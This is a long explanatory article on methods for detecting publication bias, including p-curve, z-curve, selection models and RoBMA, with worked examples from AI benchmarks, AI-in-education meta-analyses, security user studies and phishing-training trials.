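Usually nobody knows the true effect. The excess-significance test, which Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed in 2007, uses the average effect in the meta-analysis instead. It calculates each study's power to detect that average and adds up the results to get E, the expected number of significant results. If O is the observed number and n is the number of studies, the test statistic is

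A = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the invented set, the published average of 1.14 points implies a power of 60%, so E is 45.4. With O = 50, A is only 1.2 (p = 0.27), and the test does not detect that 25 results went unpublished. This is because selective publication raised the average effect, which raised the estimated power and made the excess look small.

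The test also assumes that every study has the same true effect. Stanley and colleagues relaxed this assumption in 2021 with a version that allows for heterogeneity. If τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, a study's expected chance of a significant positive result is

1 − Φ((1.96 × SE − average effect)/√(SE² + τ²))

*Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* (2026) applied this version to 172 meta-analyses. The expected share of significant results was 37.4%, and the observed share was 4.5 percentage points higher. Dividing this excess by the expected share of non-significant results, 62.6%, gives the paper's estimate that selection turned 7.1% of non-significant results into significant ones. The same calculation gives 16% for the invented set, although half the non-significant results are missing. The calculation estimates the share of non-significant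 results that became significant, not the share that is missing, and the inflated average also lowers the 16% figure.

Another approach averages the "observed power" of the individual studies, although observed power is a poor guide to any single study's true power. The 75 published results have an average observed power of 58%. This is again below the 67% of results that were significant, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The Replication Index, or R-Index, tries to correct for the inflation by subtracting this difference from the average observed power. Here it gives 58 − (67 − 58), or 50%, which is exactly right only because the true power is 50%. If there were no effect and only significant results were published, the R-Index would be about 27%, although the true rate is 5%.

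These calculations can reveal selective reporting when one article reports several studies. If four studies each have 50% power, the chance that all four are significant is 6%. *Bias detection* describes an analysis by Francis of 44 psychology articles with at least four studies each. For 36 of them, the chance of so many significant results was below 10%. Daniël Lakens, who wrote the chapter, co-authored one of the 44 articles and confirms that his team reported its results selectively.

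### The caliper test

The caliper test compares the number of results just above the significance threshold with the number just below, and it doesn't require an estimate of power. Without selection, z-scores should follow a smooth curve, so two narrow, adjacent intervals should contain similar numbers of results.

Schimmack used intervals 0.39 wide, which is 20% of the threshold. In the invented set, 15 results fall in the interval just above 1.96 and 8 in the one just below. A fair coin tossed 23 times would come up heads at least 15 times about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence of selection. With ten times as many tests and the same proportions, the evidence would be overwhelming.

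Narrower intervals contain fewer results, while wider ones may include a real slope in the curve. The test also does not estimate how many results are missing. A large literature can have a statistically significant but trivial break at the threshold, and a heavily selected literature can have most of its published results far above the threshold.

### P-curve

P-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, uses only significant results. It tests whether selective reporting alone could explain them. If none of the studied effects exists, a significant p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05. Real effects produce more p-values near zero. The 50 significant results in the invented set show this pattern:

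| p-value | Below 0.01 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.04–0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 27 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The current version of the test has three steps:

1. Divide each p-value by 0.05, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it to the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the curve to its left. A value of 0.5 becomes 0, and a value of 0.05 becomes −1.64.
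3. Add up these numbers and divide by the square root of how many there are.

A result below −1.64 is significant evidence that at least one of the effects is real. The result for the invented set is about −6.7. A second test checks whether the distribution of p-values is flatter than studies with 33% power would produce. Neither test measures publication bias, and both would give the same result whether all the non-significant results were missing or none were.

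The shape of the curve can also reveal p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) derives conditions under which the curve never rises towards 0.05 without p-hacking, so a pile-up of p-values just below 0.05 is suspicious.

*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) recommends abandoning the p-curve tests. A p-value very close to 0.05 turns into a large positive number in step 2, so it can cancel out several strong results. Stronger evidence can also weaken the overall result. If a study's p-value falls from 0.051 to 0.049, the study enters the analysis and counts against a real effect.

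Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that p-curve has these properties but argues that they rarely matter. In the paper's simulations, adding a p-value of 0.04988 to sets of about ten studies reduced the test's power by 0.1% to 5%. The p-curve app also shows how the result changes without the most extreme values. In the invented set, adding that p-value would move the result only from −6.7 to −6.2. The sensitivity is therefore mainly a problem for small sets, but these are common. Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed 186 papers and found the typical p-curve used fewer than 20 results.

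They also found that 84% of the p-curves showed "evidential value" and only 4% showed a lack of it. Evidential value is a weak standard, because a set of results can meet it with one real effect among many false positives.

The app's estimate of average power is a more serious problem. Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* (2025), a post on Schimmack's blog, describes a simulation by Morey and Davis-Stober in which p-curve estimated average power at 87% when it was actually 66%. Simonsohn replies that p-curve was off by only about 1% in earlier simulations with widely varying power, and blames the larger errors on a few studies with power above 99%. But a broad literature will often include such studies. The Reproducibility Project repeated published psychology studies, and 36% of the replications succeeded, according to Replication Index's *Is z-curve just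 another p-curve* (2026). P-curve estimated the original studies' power at 91%.

### Z-curve step by step

Z-curve also uses significant results to estimate average power, but it allows power to vary. Schimmack developed it with Jerry Brunner and František Bartoš, so many of the arguments in its favour come from people with a stake in it. The main steps are:

1. Convert each p-value to a z-score, ignore the sign and keep the values above 1.96.
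2. Assume that the tests come from several groups, whose true effects are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 standard errors. Their powers are about 5%, 17%, 52%, 85%, 98% and, for the last two, nearly 100%.
3. Work out the distribution of significant z-scores that each group would produce. This is a normal curve, folded at zero because the signs are gone and cut off at 1.96.
4. Find the weights, w, that make the combined curve fit the published results best: f(z) = Σ w_j × f_j(z), where f_j is the curve for group j.
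5. Calculate the expected replication rate, Σ w_j × power_j. This is the share of the significant results that should be significant again in exact repetitions.
6. Calculate the expected discovery rate, 1/Σ(w_j/power_j). Dividing by power allows for the larger number of failures behind each significant result from a weak test.
7. Compare the expected discovery rate with the observed one, and repeat the process on bootstrap samples to get confidence intervals.

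In the invented set, an ideal fit would give nearly all the weight to the group at 2, so the expected discovery rate would be about 50%. At that rate, 50 significant results imply about 100 tests, 25 more than were published. But the estimate would be imprecise: even if an analyst knew that all the tests had equal power, the 95% interval for that power from 50 significant z-scores would be about 32% to 68%. That interval includes the observed rate of 67%, so the data would still be compatible with no missing results.

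The difference between the two expected rates matters most when tests vary in power. The Replication Index post on p-curve describes a simulation in which half of the significant results were false positives and half came from tests with 80% power. The expected replication rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80%, or 42.5%. P-curve estimated 44% and z-curve 42%, both close to the expected rate. But the expected discovery rate is 1/(0.5/0.05 + 0.5/0.80), or 9%, because each false positive implies about 19 unpublished nonsignificant results. Z-curve estimated 11%, while p-curve does not estimate this rate.

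*Bias detection*, whose author developed neither method, applies z-curve to the simulated studies of a non-existent effect that it used to test PET. The estimated discovery rate was 5.3% (interval 5.0% to 11.9%), close to the true 5%. This is an easy case, since almost every non-significant result was missing and every test had the same power.

### Selection in medical abstracts

Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of (Randomized) Clinical Trials in Medical Journals*, applied z-curve to about 6,000 abstracts from five journals, using one randomly chosen result from each. The observed discovery rate was 69.7%, but the expected rate was 30% (interval 20% to 41%). Taken literally, these figures mean that a non-significant result was about 19% as likely to appear as a significant one.

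The gap includes selective emphasis as well as missing trials. Abstracts are short, and researchers may mention their significant findings there and report the rest in the body of the paper.

The expected discovery rate also limits how many significant results can be false positives. A formula by Sorić gives the maximum share, for a significance threshold α:

(1 − discovery rate)/discovery rate × α/(1 − α)

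With a discovery rate of 30% and a threshold of 5%, the maximum share of false positives among significant results is 12%. Schimmack and Bartoš report 13% for the combined data, with an interval from 8% to 21%. Most significant results in these abstracts therefore probably reflect real effects, even though selection has exaggerated their size. The formula assumes that every test of a real effect has 100% power, so the actual share is usually lower. For the invented set, the formula gives a maximum of 5%, although none of the 50 significant results is a false positive.

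Z-curve is less reliable for predicting replications. It predicted that 65% of the significant medical results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. Schimmack and Bartoš acknowledge that actual replication rates tend to be lower than z-curve's estimates, and expect a rate between 30% and 65%.

### Selection models

A selection model describes both the distribution of true effects and the chance that a result gets published. The three-parameter version estimates the average effect, the heterogeneity and a weight, w, which is how likely a non-significant result is to be published compared with a significant one. In the invented set, w is 0.5, so a test's overall chance of publication is

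power + w × (1 − power) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The model calculates the probability of a published result by multiplying the result's ordinary probability by its publication weight, then dividing by the overall chance of publication. A computer then searches for the three values that make the published results most probable.

For the invented set, the search would recover the true gap of 1 point and the true weight of 0.5. But even if the analyst knew that all the true gaps were the same, the 95% interval for the weight would run from about 0.2 to 1.1, which includes the value for no selection, 1. Like the excess-significance test, the caliper test and z-curve, the selection model can't establish that a quarter of the 100 results are missing.

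Selection models also depend on correct assumptions. They usually assume that true effects follow a normal distribution and that all non-significant results are equally likely to be published. Schimmack simulated a literature with a skewed distribution of true effects, in which a result's chance of publication varied gradually with the study's power. Half the non-significant results were missing, but the model estimated their publication weight as 1.20, which would mean they were more likely to be published than significant results. The true average effect was zero, but selection raised the ordinary estimate to 0.13, and the model's correction raised it further, to 0.17.

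### Averaging over models with RoBMA

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) averages the estimates of many models instead of relying on one. It includes models with and without an effect, with and without heterogeneity, and with different kinds of publication bias. The standard set has six selection models, PET, PEESE and the option of no bias, which makes 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 combinations. Each model gains or loses weight in the average according to how well it predicted the data.

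A simplified version applies two models to the invented set. One assumes no selection, and the other treats every publication weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance. The data are about 2.4 times as probable under the selection model as under the other. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, raises the probability of selection from 50% to about 70%. The averaged estimate is about 1.06 points, between the uncorrected 1.14 and the true 1.00.

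*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, updated every two months, that uses RoBMA. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. Students who used AI did better by 0.52 standard deviations on average, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.72. RoBMA gave a Bayes factor of 0.36 for publication bias, so the data were about 2.8 times as probable without bias as with it. The effect corrected for bias was 0.50.

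This is only weak evidence against bias, as Strohmaier and colleagues acknowledge, and it leaves a 27% probability that bias is present. The interval for the corrected effect is also much wider, from 0.00 to 0.72. The lower end is zero because RoBMA assigns about a 4% probability to models with no effect. The meta-analysis also excluded theses and other unpublished work, where disappointing results might be easier to find.

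Other analyses of AI in education have found more bias. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, a 2026 meta-analysis of science and technology subjects estimated an effect of only 0.08 after adjusting for publication bias. A widely cited 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan reported large benefits from ChatGPT. Six days after it was published, Bartoš and colleagues released a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis.

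### What a plot of z-scores can show

In *Z-Curve Plot*, Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) propose plotting the z-scores as a histogram and drawing each model's predictions on top. They simulated 300 studies with an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, then kept each non-significant or negative result with a probability of 50%, which left 182 studies. The funnel plot of these studies showed no clear asymmetry, and Egger's test did not detect any (p = 0.21), but the histogram showed a jump in the number of results at z = 1.96, the threshold for significance.

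An ordinary meta-analysis and PET both predicted a smooth curve, with too many non-significant results and too few significant ones. The selection model and RoBMA reproduced the jump. Both estimated 0.31, which was closer to the true value than the ordinary meta-analysis's estimate of 0.36. The selection model had an advantage because Bartoš and Schimmack had removed studies in exactly the way it assumes.

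A sharp break in the distribution of z-scores at 1.96 is harder to explain without selective reporting than an asymmetrical funnel plot is. A funnel plot can be asymmetrical because small studies have larger true effects, but a mixture of different true effects still produces a smooth distribution of z-scores.

Selection can depend on the direction of a result as well as its significance. Bartoš and Schimmack also re-examined 37 trials of attempts to change people's behaviour by comparing them with other people. The original meta-analysis had found an average effect of 0.17 and considered publication bias unlikely, partly on the basis of Egger's test (p = 0.64). The histogram showed a break at zero instead of at the significance threshold of 1.96, which suggests that researchers had withheld results in the wrong direction. The three-parameter selection model missed this because its only step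 was at 1.96. RoBMA, which includes models with a step at zero, gave a corrected effect of −0.01.

That result is less certain than the simulation. Bartoš and Schimmack warn that histograms of 10 to 30 results are usually uninformative, and 37 is not many more. The method can also raise false alarms. They applied it to a project that had published all its replications, whatever the results, and found moderate evidence of publication bias in three sets of studies.

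### How often the methods detect missing results

Schimmack's July 2026 simulations compared six methods under 5,184 combinations of conditions. In the biased conditions, about 70% of the non-significant results were missing. Averaged over all conditions, no method detected the bias 80% of the time. The best two were z-curve and the three-parameter selection model. The table shows how often each detected bias when publication depended on a sharp step at the significance threshold, and when it depended gradually on power:

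| False positives among significant results | Studies | Selection model, step | Z-curve, step | Selection model, gradual | Z-curve, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77% | 43% | 37% | 46% |
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| 20% | 100 | 38% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 58% | 41% | 21% | 33% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 52% | 34% | 7% | 33% |

Both methods detected bias well when there were 1,000 studies, no false positives and a sharp step. When the literature mixed real effects with false positives, they usually missed severe bias, even with 1,000 studies. Z-curve came close to 80% power when there were more than 300 significant results and many were only just significant.

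Schimmack therefore recommends estimating the amount of bias, with a confidence interval, instead of only testing for it. Z-curve's 95% intervals contained the true amount in 97% of the simulations, compared with only about half for the selection model's. The selection model's intervals were also reliable when there was little heterogeneity, no false positives and a sharp step, containing the true amount 94% of the time.

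Z-curve's intervals achieve this partly by being wide. In a reanalysis of 862 results on social priming, the idea that subtle cues influence behaviour, the selection model estimated that between 27% and 49% of non-significant results were missing, while z-curve's interval ran from 0% to 86%. A range that wide reveals little about whether the literature is biased, but the selection model's narrower range may give false confidence.

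Schimmack's simulation design had already been used to validate z-curve's intervals, and it may not include the conditions where z-curve does worst. Schimmack discusses one such condition, which Pek and colleagues raised in 2026. If journals prefer large effects even among significant results, z-curve overestimates the expected discovery rate and underestimates bias. According to Schimmack, this error may reach 10 percentage points, but p-hacking would usually lower the estimate, so the two errors could cancel, though not necessarily.

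The critics also disagree with the developers about who should check such methods. Lakens (2025), in *Why we should stop using statistical techniques*, quotes Morey's view that researchers should stop using such techniques until statistical experts have properly vetted them. Morey was writing about p-curve, whose papers appeared in psychology journals. The main z-curve papers also appeared in a psychology journal, so the concern applies to both methods. More simulations by people who developed neither z-curve nor its rivals would help settle how far to trust z-curve.

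### Applying the methods to AI benchmarks

Few machine-learning papers report p-values, so an analyst would have to rebuild the z-scores from tables of results, which usually means guessing how often the models disagree. In the invented set, a 1-point gap has a z-score of about 1.95 if the models disagree on 10% of questions and 2.8 if they disagree on 5%. Errors of this size would blur any break at 1.96, making the caliper test and the histogram much less useful. Z-curve would also be less reliable, because it depends on how many results are only just significant.

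The methods also test for the wrong kind of selection if researchers never calculated significance. A team that publishes whenever its model beats the baseline is selecting at a z-score of zero. In the running example with 500 questions, A leads in about 76 of 100 tests, and 10 or 11 of those leads are significant. If only the leads are published, the observed discovery rate is 14%, barely above the true power of 11%. Z-curve would detect almost nothing wrong, although a quarter of the results are missing and the average published lead is 1.6 points instead of 1. A selection model with a step at zero would suit this case better, but only if at least a few losses had been published.

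Very large samples can make a p-curve uninformative, because even modest effects then have p-values close to zero. This happened when Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, examined 291 estimates of how much pupils fell behind during the pandemic. The median sample had 50,000 pupils. A caliper test found no robust evidence of selection at the significance threshold. The average loss was 0.14 standard deviations before correction and 0.12 after correction with either the selection model or RoBMA.

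Some language benchmarks are large enough for the same thing to happen. The QQP test set has 390,965 questions, and the average gain that Card and colleagues recorded on it, 0.36 points, is about nine standard errors. A p-curve of such gains would show overwhelming evidence of real differences between the models' scores, even if the researchers had tuned their own model more carefully than the baseline or left out the datasets on which their model lost.

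When many papers use the same test set, their z-scores also share chance errors from its questions and its baseline. A thousand z-scores from one benchmark therefore contain less information than the thousand independent studies in Schimmack's largest simulations.

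## An audit of ten years of security user studies

User studies in cyber security test how people deal with passwords, warnings, phishing emails and similar problems. Methods for detecting selective reporting work better on these studies than on benchmark papers, because user studies usually report p-values and vary widely in size. In 2020, Groß applied several of these methods to a decade of user studies.

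### From 1,157 papers to 431 tests

The audit builds on an earlier literature review, for which Coopamootoo and Groß searched ten journals and conferences for user studies published between 2006 and 2016. The sample shrank at every step:

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Search results | 1,157 papers |
| User studies with quantitative results | 146 papers |
| Empirical studies with a stated sample size | 123 papers |
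| Papers with extractable tests | 54 papers |
| Effects extracted from those papers | 650 tests |
| Effects left after exclusions | 431 tests |

Groß discarded 219 of the 650 effects. For 139 of them, the papers left out information needed to calculate the effect. Another 54 came from unsuitable tests, such as a test for two separate groups applied to one group measured twice. Most of the other 26 were comparisons of several factors at once. The remaining 431 effects came from 47 papers, about nine per paper.

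Poor reporting accounts for most of the lost papers. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (Groß, 2020) examined 114 papers with p-values from the same collection. A complete result includes a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which usually reflect the sample size) and a p-value, so readers can check each against the others. Of the 1,775 results, 252 (14%) were complete, and 68 of the papers (60%) had no complete results. In the *Journal of Media Psychology*, which has reporting standards, every paper had at least one.

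Software that recalculates p-values flagged 34 of the 252 complete results as inconsistent, though five of these were false alarms. Thirteen errors changed a conclusion. Researchers had wrongly called 12 results significant and only one non-significant. Some papers contained several errors, so the 13 can't be treated as independent, but honest slips alone would probably have produced a more even split.

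Groß argues that the 431 tests come from the papers with the most careful reporting, so the audit is more likely to understate the field's problems than to exaggerate them. This is plausible, but nobody can check it without the missing numbers. The sample is also narrower than "cyber security user studies" suggests, since 77 of the 114 papers in the reporting study came from one conference, the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security.

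### Significance and power

Of the 431 tests, 232 (54%) were significant at the 5% level. Groß applied a Bonferroni correction within each group of related tests, which left 165 (38%) significant. Only about a third of the papers in the reporting study had used any correction. The 67 results that lost significance aren't necessarily false, because a correction also reduces power.

To estimate power, Groß assumed true effects of a given size instead of using the effects that the studies had observed. This avoids the circularity of "observed power". The assumed sizes are Cohen's conventional small, medium and large effects, which are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations for a difference between two groups:

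| Assumed effect | Median power if the whole sample had gone into one test | Median power of the actual tests | Average power of the actual tests | Average power after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21% | 12% | 34% | 24% |
| Medium | 83% | 68% | 66% | 57% |
| Large | 100% | 98% | 86% | 79% |

The tests had low power to detect small effects. For medium effects, the distribution of power had two peaks, one above 80% and another much lower. Groß suggests that the upper peak consists of studies designed to have 80% power. It may also arise because power can't exceed 100%, so studies with 300, 600 and 1,200 participants all end up close together at the top. At least a quarter of the tests had almost 100% power to detect a medium effect, which is more than a researcher aiming for 80% would need.

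Groß also writes that half the tests had 80% power for a medium effect. The median of 68% means that fewer than half did.

### Larger effects in smaller studies

The funnel plot was clearly asymmetric. Groß averaged the effects and standard errors within each of the 47 papers and ran the Begg-Mazumdar test, which gave τ = 0.349 (p < 0.001). Papers with less precise results reported larger effects, and Groß concludes that small studies without significant effects went unpublished.

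Averaging within papers was sensible because nine tests on the same participants are not independent. But the studies measured very different things, with no common direction that could be called positive. At least three-quarters of the effects of every type have a positive sign, so the plot comes close to showing absolute values, and plotting absolute values creates asymmetry from noise alone.

The next analysis, which explicitly used absolute values, compared the size of each of 396 effects with the test's power to detect a medium effect. Groß found that effects were smaller in tests with higher power (τ = −0.338, p < 0.001). A regression line through the same data estimated a typical log odds ratio of 0.47 at 100% power. Multiplying by √3/π, or about 0.55, converts this to d = 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.40.

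A rough calculation indicates how much of this slope noise could explain. Suppose every test compares two equal groups and the true effect is always 0.26. A test with 20% power to detect a medium effect has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations. The table compares Groß's regression line with the average absolute effect under two publication rules:

| Power for a medium effect | Every result published | Only significant results published | Groß's regression line |
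|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.76 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.26 | about 0.3 | 0.26 |

Noise alone would therefore produce about a third of the rise, so something else must explain the rest. Partial selection would put the line where it is, halfway between the two publication rules.

Small studies could also have had larger true effects. Groß doubts that researchers knowingly used small samples to study large effects, because the field has few reliable estimates to base that choice on. But this argument covers only deliberate planning, and small laboratory studies may produce larger effects than big online ones whatever the researchers expected.

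The estimate of 0.26 is less speculative than most extrapolations, because many of the tests had close to 100% power. But it averages over unrelated questions, power explains only about 8% of the variation in effects, and the interval treats tests from the same paper as independent. The estimate is most useful as a warning to anyone planning a study. For 80% power, a study needs about 460 participants to detect an effect of 0.26, compared with about 130 for a medium effect. The median study in the review had 138 participants, which gives 33% power for an effect of 0.26.

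### Was there an excess of significant results?

Groß also ran the excess-significance test and reported a significant excess for all three assumed effects. The counts support this only for small effects. Multiplying the average power by 431 gives the number of significant results to expect:

| Assumed effect | Expected | Observed | Published test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 147 | 232 | 41.8 |
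| Medium | 284 | 232 | 9.6 |
| Large | 371 | 232 | 16.0 |

The statistic squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, so it is large whether there are too many significant results or too few. The observed count is the same in every row, but the expected count rises with the assumed effect, so the statistic falls until the two counts match and then rises. Its rise from 9.6 to 16.0 therefore means that there were fewer significant results than large effects would produce. The corrected results follow the same pattern, with 165 observed and about 103, 246 and 340 expected as the assumed effect grows.

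(The published statistics don't follow from the published averages either. With these counts, the formula gives about 76, 28 and 371. The direction of each difference doesn't depend on which set is right.)

Whether the field has an excess of significant results depends on how large its true effects are. If they were all about 0.4, the tests' average power would be roughly 54%, and complete reporting would produce about as many significant results as Groß found. If they were all 0.26, average power would be about 40%, and about 60 of the 232 significant results would be excess. The excess appears only if the low estimate from the regression is right, so it is not separate evidence of bias.

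Groß also checked whether significant results were concentrated just below p = 0.05, and found signs that they were before correction for multiple comparisons but not after. Groß takes this to suggest that researchers made the correction only when their results would stay significant. A simpler explanation is that a Bonferroni correction in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which would scatter any cluster near 0.05 whatever the researchers had done.

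### Are most of the results false?

*Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (Groß, 2021) used the same collection of papers to estimate the positive predictive value, the probability that a significant result reflects a real effect. Ioannidis's formula for this value uses power, the significance threshold α, and two numbers that nobody has measured. The prior is the share of tested effects that are real. The bias, u, is the share of otherwise non-significant results that become significant findings through flawed design, flexible analysis or selective reporting.

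true positives = prior × [power + u × (1 − power)]

false positives = (1 − prior) × [α + u × (1 − α)]

positive predictive value = true positives/(true positives + false positives)

(The 2021 paper's version has a misplaced term in the denominator.)

In the main scenario, the prior is 20%, u is 0.3 and true effects are medium-sized. The average power after correction was 57% in the 2020 audit. Out of 1,000 tests, 200 would then examine real effects. Of these, 114 would be significant, and bias would add 30% of the other 86, making 140. Of the 800 tests of effects that don't exist, 40 would be significant by chance, and bias would add 228 more. Only 140 of the 408 significant results, or 34%, would be true. Groß reports almost the same share, with 48 of 142 corrected significant results expected to be true. (The sequel counts 142 out of 444 tests, where the audit counted 165 out of 431.)

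Bias contributes most of the false positives in this scenario, and low power matters much less. Even with 100% power, only 43% of the significant results would be true. Putting the other priors and levels of bias that Groß considered into the formula, again with 57% power, gives a wide range:

| Prior | No bias | Well-run trial (u = 0.2) | Weak trial (u = 0.3) | Heavily biased study (u = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
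| 10% | 56% | 23% | 19% | 11% |
| 20% | 74% | 41% | 34% | 22% |
| 50% | 92% | 73% | 68% | 53% |

The paper's title is true in six of these 12 cases. Groß defends the main scenario by arguing that well-run randomized trials are rare in the field and that exploratory studies are common. Both claims are reasonable, but they don't determine whether u is 0.1 or 0.3, or whether one in five tested effects is real.

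The data can't show which assumptions are right. After correction, 32% of the tests in the sequel were significant. A prior of 50% with no bias predicts 31% and implies that 92% of significant results are true, while a prior of 20% with u = 0.2 predicts 32% and implies that 41% are true. The main scenario fits slightly worse than either, since it predicts that 41% of tests would be significant. The sequel therefore shows what follows from pessimistic assumptions, but its title presents one of those consequences as a finding.

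Groß also calculated the likelihood ratio, which doesn't need a prior. It is the test's power divided by the p-value, and its median among the corrected significant results was 5.2. Groß interprets this as a true result being five times as likely as a false one whatever the prior, but that is correct only if the prior is 50%. The ratio multiplies the prior odds, so 5.2 turns a prior of 50% into 84%, 20% into 57% and 10% into 37%. To be 95% sure of such a result, a reader would have had to be 78% sure before the study.

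A ratio of 5.2 is surprisingly low. Because a significant p-value is below 0.05, this ratio implies a power of at most 26%, but the median corrected test in the 2020 audit had 53% power for a medium effect. Either the tests with the least power produced a disproportionate share of the significant results, or the two papers' calculations don't match.

In another respect, the likelihood ratio is too generous, because it uses the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, as p-values do. Groß had planned to use the probability of the exact result, which the pharmacologist David Colquhoun recommends for judging a single test, but too many papers lacked the necessary data. For a test with 80% power and a p-value of exactly 0.05, Groß's method gives a ratio of 16 and Colquhoun's gives about 2.4.

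Finally, Groß tried to test whether studies with stronger evidence get more citations. The statistical model failed to converge, so the conclusion that strength of evidence has little effect on citations has no real support.

All three studies use the same collection of papers, so they don't independently confirm one another and can't show whether the field has improved since 2016.

### Four large studies of phishing training

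Large trials show more directly whether earlier effects were exaggerated, and phishing training has had several. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, which covers 142 papers, reports many contradictory findings on how best to train people.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. The organisation randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Each month, every employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

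Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. In the main statistical model, training multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.905 (95% interval 0.863 to 0.950), equivalent to d = 0.06, which is far below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The model may slightly understate the benefit because it adjusted for how often each person had failed before, which training could itself have reduced. But the unadjusted averages imply only d = 0.08.

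Ho and colleagues had calculated that about 2,700 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference with 90% power, allowing for multiple comparisons. They could detect a much smaller difference because they had about 3,950 people in each group and followed them for months.

A typical study in Groß's collection could not have measured this effect. With 138 participants, it would have had about 6% power to detect an effect of 0.055, the unrounded figure. Only estimates of at least 0.33, six times the true effect, would have been significant, and 18% of the significant results would have pointed in the wrong direction.

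The experiment also showed why a control group is essential. A fake email about a password reset fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation email before training and the password email afterwards would see the failure rate fall by 29 percentage points even if the training did nothing.

In an earlier trial, training seemed to do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months, and showed a training page to half of those who fell for one. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times. If both halves received the same number of emails, these are click rates of about 6.1% and 5.2%, equivalent to an effect of about 0.09 towards more clicking. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered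 the page said it made them feel safe, so false confidence may be one cause.

The effects in the two trials were in opposite directions, but both were very small. The trials also tested different pages in different workplaces, so the true effect may differ between them.

A third study at first reported a more encouraging result. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a conference poster from a study at a US financial technology firm, reported that "training has an impact" and that interactive training had increased the reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. The poster's abstract gives a sample of about 4,000. The later paper, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), covers 12,511 people and reaches the opposite conclusion. The reversal is consistent with an exaggerated early result that shrank in a larger sample, although a change in the analysis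 could also explain it.

A large sample doesn't fix an unfair comparison. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated phishing campaigns. Employees who had clicked on one email, and so seen the training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the rest. People who click once tend to click often, so this gap doesn't show that training doubled the risk. After adjusting for stable differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimated the increase at 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Even this estimate doesn't separate the effect of training from that of clicking, because everyone who clicked also saw the page.

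### Knowledge, behaviour and the published average

The published average for security training is much higher. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies in a meta-analysis:

| Outcome | Average effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
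| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

According to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, 48 of the studies measured predictors of behaviour and 33 measured behaviour itself, sometimes by asking participants what they did. The figure of 0.36 comes from studies that compared separate groups.

Prümmer and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that current training shows a "clear inability" to change behaviour, because an interval that reaches 0.80 is compatible with a large benefit. The field trials are much stronger evidence that one common kind of training has little effect on clicking.

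The gap between 0.75 and 0.06 partly reflects differences in what the studies measured, so it can't be used to estimate publication bias. Most of the 69 studies measured something other than behaviour, and learning about phishing is easier than resisting it on a busy day. Ho and colleagues suggest that field trials also find smaller effects than laboratory studies because employees spend less time on the training. Volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on it, whereas more than half of the training sessions at the health system ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Training that people read may work better. Employees who completed an interactive session were less likely to fail later than those who saw one without finishing it (odds ratio 0.81), but they had chosen to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

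The health system also required all staff to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people who had taken it recently did better. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a substantial benefit that wears off within a year, but not a lasting one, because the study had no group that had never taken the course.

Prümmer and colleagues propose that future studies use their averages as the smallest effect worth detecting. This would repeat the mistake of planning a study around a published estimate that may be inflated. A study planned for an effect of 0.75 needs only about 28 people per group. If the true effect is the one Ho and colleagues found, that study would have 5% to 6% power, and any significant estimate would be at least nine times too large.
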